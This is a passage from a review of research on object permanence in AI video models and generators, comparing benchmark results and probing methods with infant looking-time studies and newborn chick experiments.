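In *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (September 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked people to compare the continuations instead. In their benchmark, a generator receives 2.5 seconds of video and a written prompt, and must continue the video. The benchmark has 150 types of animated scene, 90 about object permanence and 60 about solidity. Several are based on Baillargeon's experiments, including one in which an object passes behind a screen with a low window. In others, marked boxes containing objects swap places, or a ball rolls towards a hole that may be too small for it.

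Twenty people compared pairs of continuations from 14 models without knowing which model had made which. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, it should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. The table shows 7 of the 14 models.

| Model | What it does with the opening clip | Rating | Comparisons won (ties count as half) |
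|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Generates the whole event anew | 1724 | 78% |
| MiniMax H3 | Generates the whole event anew | 1724 | 78% |
| PWM-WROP | Continues from the clip | 1680 | 73% |
| Seedance 2.5 | Generates the whole event anew | 1650 | 70% |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Repaints the clip frame by frame | 1518 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine | Continues from the clip | 1457 | 44% |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues from the clip | 1248 | 19% |

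The researchers made their own model, PWM-WROP, by training an existing generator, Cosmos3-Nano, on 1.5 million videos of the same 150 types of scene. Its rating is 223 points above Grok Imagine's, the next-best model that continues from the clip, so it should win about 78% of comparisons between the two. It ranked first on scenes where a moving screen hid a group of stationary objects, but eighth on collisions.

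Zhang and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that training can improve object permanence. The result is encouraging, but PWM-WROP was the only model trained on versions of every scene type in the test. The researchers also did not include Cosmos3-Nano without the extra training, so it is unclear how much the training helped. A test on unfamiliar types of scene would show whether PWM-WROP had learned something more general.

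The low ratings of some other models are also hard to interpret. Seven of the 14 models repaint the opening clip frame by frame, so they cannot show what happens after it ends, even if they could predict it. The human raters judged object permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the prompt, so a rating does not measure object permanence alone. The rankings for particular kinds of scene are based on only about 5 to 14 judgments per model.

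In one of the researchers' examples, three balls rolled into a tunnel and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth. In another, a ball lay under the front one of three cups on a turntable, which then turned halfway round. Seedance 2.5 showed the ball under the cup that was now at the front, as if the ball had stayed in place while its cup moved away. The researchers picked these examples to contrast with their own model's successes, so the examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

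Because the ratings are relative, even the best-rated model could fail most scenes. In one scene, a ball rolled towards a barrier with a hole half as wide as the ball. Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, which share first place, both generated videos in which the ball passed through. Researchers would need to count the continuations in which the right objects come back to find out how often generators preserve hidden objects, and score the timing of their return separately.

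## What a video model retains of a hidden object

Xie and Alanwar's *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a model that learned by filling in masked parts of videos, and took a reading about every quarter of a second. Such readings can show what a model retains while an object is hidden, which remains unclear when a video generator brings the object back late or a model gets a single score for a whole clip. V-JEPA 2's predictions usually left out a moving ball within 0.3 seconds of its disappearance. But this result depends on how much of the surrounding picture the model receives, and a faint trace of the ball lasts much longer.

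### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar call their method a belief probe. "Belief" here means only that the model's prediction for a hidden place is more like a scene with the ball than a scene without it. V-JEPA 2 stays unchanged throughout the test, which works like this:

1. A program renders a ball moving along a straight row at constant speed.
2. The video then splits into two versions. In one the ball keeps going, and in the other it vanishes. The versions are identical outside the strip where the ball travels.
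3. From that moment on, the researchers withhold the strip from the encoder, which has seen the ball for about half a second. The encoder still receives the rest of the picture.
4. The predictor fills in the representations of the missing strip.
5. The encoder also processes both full versions, strip included. This supplies two reference representations, one with the ball and one without.
6. At the place where the ball should be, the researchers check which reference the prediction is closer to. They do this for every 0.27 seconds of video.

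Each reading is the percentage of 60 scenes in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. The strip is missing from the input rather than covered by something in the scene, whereas infants in occlusion experiments can see the screen that hides the object.

A model without memory would not necessarily score the 50% expected from guessing. It might fill the strip with background, which is closer to the version without the ball, or its predictions might be biased towards a ball for a reason unrelated to memory. The researchers therefore ran a never-shown control, in which they withheld the same strip but had never shown a ball.

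The table shows the readings for three sizes of V-JEPA 2, by seconds since the ball was last visible. The controls are for the medium model.

| Ball | Model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Small | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Moving | Medium | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving | Large | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Moving | Never-shown control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
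| Stationary | Small | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% | 18% |
| Stationary | Medium | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 35% |
| Stationary | Large | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% | 25% |
| Stationary | Never-shown control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

All three models lost the moving ball by the second reading. The first reading partly reflects bias, since the control also produced a "ball" in 30% of scenes. From 0.53 seconds on, the models retained a stationary ball in an average of 13% (large), 16% (small) and 41% (medium) of scenes. A stationary ball should be easy to retain, because the model only has to repeat its last representation of the visible ball. When Xie and Alanwar copied that representation forward, the result was closer to the version with the ball in 97% to 98% of scenes.

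These scenes all came from one rendering program and used one path and one speed. No other research group has yet repeated the test, and no one has run it on filmed occlusions. Xie and Alanwar did not test the newer V-JEPA 2.1, or a model with a built-in memory for objects, which would help show how high the readings can go.

### Hiding more of the picture

V-JEPA's training masks hide about 90% of the picture for the whole clip, but the main test hides only a narrow strip, and only from partway through the clip. The models might have failed because the task was unfamiliar.

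Researchers hid a block of every frame ahead of the ball and let the models see the ball approach for 2.1 seconds. One reading after the ball had entered the hidden block, the medium model retained it in 52% of scenes, the large model in 33% and the small model in 8%. At every later reading, each model retained it in 30% of scenes or fewer.

They then also hid a random 90% of the rest of the picture, except for the ball's approach. The medium model now retained the ball in at least 87% of scenes until 1.1 seconds after it entered the block, while the control fell to 2% after the first reading. The small and large models still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds. The claim that V-JEPA 2 loses a moving object almost at once is therefore too broad, although even the medium model retained the ball in only 27% of scenes at 1.3 seconds.

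Xie and Alanwar suggest that when the surroundings are visible, the predictor fills a gap using what is next to it at the same instant, not what happened earlier. Consistent with this idea, when the ball came back into view at the end of the clip in another experiment, the medium model's prediction changed only in the last interval before the ball's return, where the reading rose from 0% to 15%. But the researchers have not shown that filling gaps this way causes the failure.

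Learning to predict representations does not necessarily cause this failure. After further training with blocks of the image masked for whole clips, the small model retained a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, though it still usually lost a stationary one. When the researchers also used masks that began partway through a clip, the model retained a stationary ball but predicted that a moving one would stop where it was last visible.

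### The trace that remains

A reading of 0% does not mean that the prediction contains nothing of the ball. To measure what remains, Xie and Alanwar placed each prediction on a line between the two references. If p is the prediction, A the representation without the ball and B the representation with it, the position is:

(p − A) · (B − A) / |B − A|²

Predictions are scored on a scale where 0 matches the version without the ball and 1 matches the version with it. For a moving ball, the medium model's prediction scored 0.43 after about half a second and 0.33 after 2.9 seconds. In the control, where the ball was never shown, the scores were 0.14 and 0.13. Scores were similarly low when the ball had already left the frame when the hiding began, so the model's trace of the ball relates to where the hidden ball should be, not just to having seen a ball earlier.

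Whether this trace counts as object permanence depends on what the prediction is compared with. Let e be the prediction's distance from A minus its distance from B, divided by the distance between A and B. A positive e means the prediction is closer to B than to A, and counts as "present". At 0.27 seconds, the medium model's average e was −0.030 after it had seen the ball and −0.094 in the never-shown control. The average was higher after the model had seen the ball, but both averages are negative, so the prediction usually counts as "absent" in both cases.

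But suppose that these scenes formed a matched set of four, as in IntPhys, with the strip either containing a ball or empty at the start, and either containing a ball or empty at the end. The impossible videos' total error minus the possible videos' total error would be proportional to:

e (ball shown) − e (never shown) = −0.030 − (−0.094) = 0.064

This is positive, so the model would pass on average. A model can pass a matched set because having seen the ball has a slight but consistent effect, even when its prediction looks more like an empty strip. This may help explain how the same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys.

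A prediction between the two references could also be a hedge between two outcomes. Xie and Alanwar have not calibrated their measures on a model whose correct degree of uncertainty they know, so a position of 0.43 does not mean a 43% probability that the ball is there.

### The gap between encoder and predictor

The predictor may leave out the ball because the encoder never represented it, or because the predictor does not use the encoder's representation of it. In scenes where the ball stayed in view, a simple classifier could virtually always determine from the encoder's representations whether the ball was there. This result shows only that the encoder represents a visible ball.

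In a more informative test, a visible box closed over a ball and moved away with it. For the next 3.5 seconds, a classifier could tell from the encoder's representation of the closed box whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. However, the encoder processes all the frames in a window together, so it could combine the closed box with earlier frames that showed the ball, without maintaining a memory as the video went on.

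The predictor uses the same window, but its output rarely contained the ball. When the box opened after about half a second, the predicted interior was closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it in 5% of scenes. When the box opened after 2 seconds, this happened in none. The encoder's classifier, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in 2% of scenes at half a second and in none later.

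But a new classifier trained on the predictor's output could tell these scenes from the control scenes with at least 99% accuracy. The output therefore still depends on whether a ball went into the box, but it lacks the pattern the encoder uses to represent a ball at that place. Munakata's network likewise retained a trace of a hidden ball that was too weak to make the network reach for it, though V-JEPA 2 fails at prediction itself, the first task her network succeeded at.

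This gap may be limited to rendered scenes. When Xie and Alanwar added a coin to films of real hands, a classifier found it with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56% to 59% once the hand closed. In that case, much of the information was already missing from the encoder.

The video generator COSMOS assigned a higher probability to a ball reappearing from a stationary box than it did in control scenes, even after 2.1 seconds. With a moving box, it seemed to succeed when the control scene showed a box that had never held a ball, but not when the control scene showed a ball leaving as the box closed. COSMOS apparently raised the probability of a ball being somewhere in the scene without connecting it to the moving box.

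### Better scores without the belief

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box and the model has to fill in the inside of the box after it opens. For a ball in a moving box, the medium model's reading rose from 5% to 100%, while the controls stayed at zero. The model's IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. The model appears to have learned object permanence and improved on the benchmark as a result.

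The comparison runs do not support that explanation. They used the same rendering program, but the model never had to fill in an opened box. In one the objects moved normally, in another nothing moved, and in the third every object jumped to a random place in every frame. Each IntPhys score is an average over three training runs.

| Extra training for the medium model | Ball in an opened box | Moving ball hidden for 1.07 s | IntPhys |
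|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most 17% | 3% | 84.2% |
| Filling in opened boxes | 100% | – | 93.3% |
| Objects move normally | At most 30% | 88% | 94.3% |
| Nothing moves | At most 30% | 18% | 93.8% |
| Objects jump at random | At most 30% | 58% | 88.7% |

A model can thus gain about ten points on IntPhys without learning that a ball stays in a box. This is only weak evidence against the test, since IntPhys hides objects behind screens, not in boxes. The result for a hidden moving ball is stronger evidence, because training in which nothing moved produced a much weaker expectation about the ball than training with random jumping did, but an IntPhys score five points higher. In a further experiment, training on films of real hands taught the model to distinguish a coin still in the hand from one removed earlier, while its IntPhys score fell to about 30%, well below chance.

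How the comparison runs rank depends on the scoring rule. When the researchers used the lowest surprise over several lengths of preceding video, training with random jumping scored slightly higher than training with no movement (91.0% against 90.6%). This reversal may partly reflect how they implemented the rule, because their version gave the original medium model only 70.0%, far below published scores for V-JEPA models. Under both rules, all four kinds of extra training in the table raised the score, even the one in which objects jumped at random, so a higher score is not by itself evidence of a stronger expectation about hidden objects.

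The belief probe has a similar weakness. After each of the three comparison runs, the model retained a stationary hidden ball in 88% to 100% of scenes, including after the run in which no object ever stayed in place. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that familiarity with the rendered scenes, or a habit of copying, could produce this result. The 100% reading for boxes also comes from the same kind of scene as the training, though the reading was still between 85% and 97% with backgrounds from natural video.

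### Other attempts to look inside video models

Most other work in 2026 trained classifiers on a model's internal representations to distinguish possible from impossible videos. These classifiers usually receive information from the whole video, including any impossible outcome. They can therefore show that a model registers a violation, but not that the model represented the object while it was hidden.

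Joseph and colleagues found that their classifiers did best in the middle third of V-JEPA 2's encoder and worse towards its output. This held for object permanence as well as the other IntPhys principles. Some of the relevant information may therefore be harder to read by the time it reaches the predictor. This cannot fully explain the failure with boxes, because their contents were still readable from the encoder.

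Results on IntPhys 2 depend heavily on the classifier. Hristov and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a version of V-JEPA 2 and got 57.9% of single videos right, where chance is 50%. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) counted a scene as correct only if both possible videos scored above both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. V-JEPA 2 got 38.6% of scenes right with a linear classifier and 66.0% with one that could combine information across time. The 66.0% figure is imprecise because the test had only 51 scenes and results varied widely between training runs.

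Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames, which lowered most scores, but V-JEPA 2.1's scores did not change with two of the three kinds of classifier. A classifier that does as well on shuffled frames as on ordered ones is probably not tracking an object through an occlusion.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied generators that turn random noise into video step by step. They ran this process backwards from real videos and trained linear classifiers on the generators' internal states during this reversed process. For the best generator, the classifiers were about 81% accurate on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for V-JEPA 2. Classifiers performed at chance on the compressed video that the generator received as input, so Esmati and colleagues concluded that the generator itself constructed the physical information.

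Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, disputes this inference. He measured how much each small area of the same kind of compressed input changed from one frame to the next. A linear classifier using those changes picked the right video in 78% of IntPhys pairs. This figure for pairs is not comparable with the 81% for single videos, but it shows that the input did contain useful information and that a trained classifier can do well on IntPhys using fairly simple changes in the picture. A classifier's high accuracy on data from inside a generator is therefore weak evidence that the generator represents hidden objects.

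Even if a classifier finds information about a hidden object in a model, the model may not use it. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, tested this in small models that receive objects' positions and speeds instead of video. Internal activity associated with object permanence increased during occlusion, and suppressing it worsened predictions during difficult occlusions. But comparisons with other disruptions gave mixed results, so the effect may not have been specific to information about the hidden object.

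A model can also retain a hidden object but fail to account for what should have happened to it while it was out of view. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models in which an object or event went out of view and later returned. The models tended to resume the event where it had left off. After training with masks that began partway through a clip, V-JEPA 2 made a similar error by predicting that a moving ball would stay where it had disappeared. A test that checks only whether an object returns would miss this error.

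## What a comparison between infants and models requires

V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, and infants look about 25% longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. These numbers measure different things, since the first is a share of video pairs and the second is based on looking times averaged across babies. The model and the infants also watched different displays and learned from very different experience, so a difference between their results can have several causes.

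### Turning looking times into a percentage

To put infants on a scale like the model's, we can ask what share of them would look longer at the unexpected event if each infant saw one event of each kind. The meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues does not report this share, but a rough calculation can estimate it from their average effect of 0.290 standard deviations. If the differences in looking time follow a normal distribution, the share of infants who look longer at the unexpected event is:

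Φ(average difference / standard deviation of the differences)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The result depends on which standard deviation the 0.290 refers to:

- If it is the standard deviation of the infants' differences, the share is Φ(0.290), or 61%.
- If it is the standard deviation of single looks, and an infant's two looks are unrelated, the differences vary √2 times as much. The share is then Φ(0.290 / √2), or 58%.

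Infants who look for a long time at one event often do the same at the other, which would raise the second figure. Correcting the effect for publication bias lowers both figures.

| Estimate of the effect | Share, first method | Share, second method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.290, uncorrected | 61% | 58% |
| 0.228, corrected | 59% | 56% |
| 0.166, corrected | 57% | 55% |

These percentages are approximate, partly because a few infants look for a very long time, so looking times fit a normal distribution poorly. They also describe an average over many experiments, most of them not about hidden objects. In two replications of Wynn's doll experiment, 81% and 91% of infants looked longer at the wrong number.

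A model with 60% accuracy does not necessarily perform at the level of an infant, and one with 98% accuracy does not necessarily perform better, because much of the variation in looking time has nothing to do with the event. A baby may be sleepy or hear a noise, for example. If all infants had exactly the same expectation and differed only because of such distractions, an effect of 0.290 by the first method would mean that 61% looked longer at the impossible event in a single pair. If researchers added up each infant's looking over n pairs, the share would be Φ(0.290 × √n), which is 72% for four pairs and 88% for 16, even though the infants' expectation would be the same in each case. In practice, infants would get bored long before the sixteenth pair.

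Infant researchers usually show one pair of events to many infants, whereas machine learning researchers show hundreds or thousands of pairs to one model. The infant percentage therefore measures how consistently infants respond to a particular display, while the model's accuracy measures the share of displays it gets right. Unlike infants, a model doesn't tire, and its errors come mostly from differences between videos.

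Neither percentage measures the strength of the response. On IntPhys, V-JEPA's surprise was only slightly higher for impossible videos than for possible ones, but it was higher in nearly every pair. Infants' looking times differ by a much larger percentage, but much less consistently.

### Comparing a model with a single infant

If looking times measured each infant's knowledge well, researchers could compare a model with individual infants and not only with a group average. Durrant, Jessop and colleagues (2020), in *Does the understanding of complex dynamic events at 10 months predict vocabulary*, found little sign that they do. They tested 78 infants aged 9 to 10 months on three tasks, none of which involved hidden objects. The tasks measured whether infants could distinguish:

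- one object launching another from a similar event without a launch
- one disc chasing another from two discs moving independently
- a shape approaching a new goal from the same shape approaching its old one

As a group, the infants distinguished the events in the first two tasks, as earlier studies had found. Each infant did every task twice in the same session, but the size of an infant's preference the first time did not predict the size of that preference the second time. Preferences on one task also did not predict preferences on another, and none reliably predicted vocabulary or a later score on a standard test of cognitive development.

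Durrant and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that differences in looking time do not reliably measure an individual infant's understanding. Tiredness may have contributed, since infants looked less in the second round of two tasks. The infants may also have remembered the first round. But the group effects were just as strong in the second round, so the infants had not simply stopped responding.

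Perez and Feigenson (2021) report more stability in *Stable individual differences in infants' responses to violations of intuitive physics*. They found that infants' responses to impossible events at 11 months were related to their responses at 17 months, and that these responses predicted children's curiosity about explanations at age 3. Responses to expected events showed no such stability, so the result does not merely reflect how attentive each child was.

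In *Infants’ Domain‐General Responses to Expectancy Violations* (2026), children aged 14 to 27 months each watched 16 events, some about physical objects and some about social behaviour. A single underlying factor explained how much longer they looked at surprising events better than separate factors for physical and social events did.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Durrant and colleagues, because the children were older and the tasks were different. Showing each child more events also makes that child's score more reliable. But if some children react more strongly to anything unexpected, two infants with the same expectation about a hidden ball may look for different lengths of time. Most hidden-object experiments tested infants under 8 months with only a few trials each, so a model can be compared only with the group as a whole.

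### Giving infants and models the same videos

Researchers have checked most of the machine tests, including both versions of IntPhys and ADEPT's scenarios, on adults. Adults' responses can show that a video is clear, but not that an infant would respond to it. The meta-analysis of Wynn's experiment found tentative evidence that infants respond less to a screen than to a real stage. If a model fails on a new animation of an infant experiment, infants might fail on it too.

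In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same videos to 11-month-olds and neural networks. Their Baby Intuitions Benchmark concerns agents' goals, not hidden objects. The agents are simple shapes that move around a grid, seen from above. In each of six tasks, the infant watches eight videos in which a shape behaves consistently, then one expected and one unexpected outcome. The researchers ran the sessions over Zoom, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment.

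Two of the three networks tested predicted the shape's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. All three had trained on thousands of similar videos that showed only expected behaviour.

| Unexpected outcome | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places, and the shape goes to the one it had ignored | Looked longer (p = 0.049) | One expected the old location, and two had no clear expectation |
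| A shape keeps making a detour after the obstacle has gone | Looked longer (p = 0.008) | More surprised |
| A shape that always made needless detours makes another | No reliable difference (p = 0.119) | Not more surprised |
| The familiar shape, and not a new one, goes to a new object | No reliable difference (p = 0.071, in the opposite direction) | No difference |
| A shape goes to a new object although it could still reach its old goal | No difference (p = 0.891) | The frame-predicting network was more surprised |
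| A shape fetches a key that it no longer needs | No difference (p = 0.853) | More surprised, but only in some versions |

The infants responded as predicted on only two of the six tasks, although earlier experiments had reported that infants understand similar events in most of the other four. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as the unfamiliar key and changes in the grid's layout. If they had relied on earlier studies instead of testing infants on these videos, they would have held the networks to a standard that the infants did not meet. Any occlusion benchmark that relies on older experiments for the ages at which infants show each ability could have the same problem.

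Even the two successes look modest as percentages. A calculation like the one above suggests that about 61% of infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in the first task and 66% in the second.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' pattern of looking across the six tasks. The networks' distances were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492, where 0 is a perfect match. A baseline with zero surprise for every outcome matched the infants better than any of the networks, with a distance of 0.143.

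This result is weaker evidence against the networks than it appears. The infants' standardised averages were close to zero because infants varied so much, which favours a baseline of zero. Suppose a model had a standardised surprise of 0.5 for the unexpected outcome in every task, as its designers would want. Its distance from the infants would be at least 0.5 − 0.143 = 0.357, which is greater than the distance for two of the three networks. A fairer measure would account for the noise in the infants' responses.

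The networks are out of date, but the infant data are still useful for testing newer models. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) lists later attempts at the benchmark using transformers (the design behind most current language models) and models with explicit probabilistic reasoning.

A comparison can also cover which items are easy and which are hard, not just the overall score. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) compared models with children aged 3 to 6 on seven classes of geometric concept. Transformers were more accurate overall than the children, but largely the same classes were easy or hard for both. For hidden objects, a similar comparison could test whether a model learns about an object's height behind a screen before it learns about height inside a container,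 as infants do. Agreement on such a pattern would be less likely to be a coincidence than agreement on a single score.

### Training models on children's head-camera video

A model may differ from an infant because it learns differently or because it has seen different things. To reduce the second difference, researchers have trained models on video from cameras that children wore on their heads. For *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, a team at New York University trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of such video from three children, who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The team tested this model and three others on IntPhys 2, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

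| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE | The same head-camera collection | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.7 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

The team concludes that more video, or more childlike video, may not be enough for current models to learn intuitive physics. That may be right, but a test on which every model scores near chance can't show whether one kind of training video is better than another. The model trained on tutorials had done well on the original IntPhys, so its 54% here is weak evidence of what it learned. An easier test would be more likely to reveal a difference.

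The researchers acknowledge that 472 hours, which is about seven weeks at ten waking hours a day, is a small part of what a child sees. The video lacks information about how the children moved, which may help them learn. The recordings also start at 6 months, after the ages at which infants first looked longer in many of the occlusion experiments.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, had more success with a different kind of model. BabyZWM learned from 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged about 5 months to 5 years. During training, it received one complete frame and a random tenth of another frame from up to 0.45 seconds later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. Because it received so little of the later frame, it had to learn to use the first frame for the appearance of things and the few later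 patches for their motion.

Aw and colleagues tested BabyZWM on short scenes in which a hand moves one or two objects, such as an object with another resting on top of it. The model received the starting picture and the hand's final position, and had to predict the final picture. It was right nearly 100% of the time in most of the five categories. The standard V-JEPA 2 did about as well, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video did not. The poor result from New York may therefore be due as much to how V-JEPA learns as to what the head-camera video contains.

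Another version of BabyZWM learned from 132 hours of one child's video in a single pass, in roughly the order the child saw it. It did about as well as the main version on most tasks. Training this way is a more realistic test of learning from limited experience than V-JEPA's many passes through its 128 hours of video.

None of the scenes Aw and colleagues used tests object permanence. They left it out because it requires memory over several frames, and their model receives only one complete earlier frame. They name longer memory as an important next step. Their results show that a model can learn some everyday physics from about as much video as a 3-month-old has seen, but they don't show that it can learn to expect hidden objects to keep existing.

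### Newborn chicks and innate expectations

A video model's success cannot show whether infants' expectations are innate. Most infant experiments cannot show this either, because even a 2.5-month-old has seen many things go out of sight. The review *Origins of Knowledge* points out that infants' success at a few months of age could come from either rapid early learning or abilities that need no learning. Newly hatched chicks allow a stricter test because researchers can control everything the chicks see, and the chicks can soon walk to a hidden object.

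In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone between two display screens. For the first four days, eight chicks saw a single virtual object that never went behind anything. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it. In the tests, two virtual screens then rose and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object during the first minute.

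In a harder version, one of the screens moved to the middle, covered the object and carried it back to the side. Seven of the eight chicks again preferred the correct screen. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so the researchers could show that the effect held for individual animals, which is rarely possible with infants.

In a second experiment, researchers tried to teach some chicks the opposite of object permanence. Four chicks grew up watching the object go behind one screen and come out from behind the same screen. For the other four, it always came out from behind the other screen, without crossing the space between the screens. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples. When the object then stayed hidden, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen it had gone behind.

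Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks develop object permanence before hatching and that contrary experience does not change it. The first experiment is good evidence that chicks don't need to see occlusion to search in the right place. The second is less clear, because a chick could choose the same screen by going where it last saw the object. The version in which a screen carries the object away makes that explanation less likely, but the researchers used it only in the first experiment. Each group also had only four chicks.

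The review *Thinking chickens* reports that chicks do less well when they must use the direction a ball was moving to predict where it will come to rest out of sight. Chicks raised with objects that jumped about in plain view were also worse at finding hidden objects, according to earlier work cited by Wood and colleagues. Chicks may therefore need to see objects move smoothly, even if they don't need to see them disappear and return.

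An ability present at birth may still depend on learning before birth. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity spread across its retina, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, somewhat like an object. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on simulated waves. The networks became sensitive to edges in their early layers and to shapes in their later layers, as newborn visual systems are. Untrained networks had neither property. Pandey and colleagues did not test object permanence, so their result supports only part of the explanation that Wood and colleagues suggest.

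This complicates the comparison that Garrido and colleagues made between V-JEPA and untrained networks. A network trained only on simulated retinal waves would be a closer match to a newborn than an untrained network is, because a newborn's visual system may already have adapted to its own activity.

The best way to compare how animals and machines learn is to give them the same experience. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers raised chicks in controlled surroundings, trained artificial agents in virtual copies of them, and gave both the same tasks. The agents learned to approach a familiar object but were far worse than the chicks at recognising objects. A similar experiment on occlusion could train a video model in the two worlds from the second chick experiment. If the model learned to predict that the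 object would be behind the wrong screen, it would differ from the chicks in a way that tests on ordinary video could not reveal.

### Controls for a sound test

Each of these controls addresses a problem that arose in an earlier study or that researchers managed to avoid:

- Test infants on the videos used for the models. Stojnić and colleagues did this, but the makers of *IntPhys 2* tested only adults.
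- Pair each ending with one beginning that makes it possible and another that makes it impossible. IntPhys does this, but ADEPT's rotating-screen videos did not.
- Include the same visible change with an ordinary cause. The hint trials with two rabbits gave infants such a cause, but IntPhys has no equivalent.
- Run untrained networks on the same videos. Garrido and colleagues did this for V-JEPA.
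- Check that surprise does not rise when a change leaves the physics intact. V-JEPA failed this check on mirrored videos from IntPhys.
- Give competing models the same information. PLATO received object outlines and tracking that the networks it outperformed did not.
- Measure what the model predicts while the object is hidden, and compare this with scenes that never contained the object. The belief probe does both.
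- Choose the scoring settings before seeing the results. V-JEPA's published scores on GRASP and InfLevel used the best of five settings for each principle.
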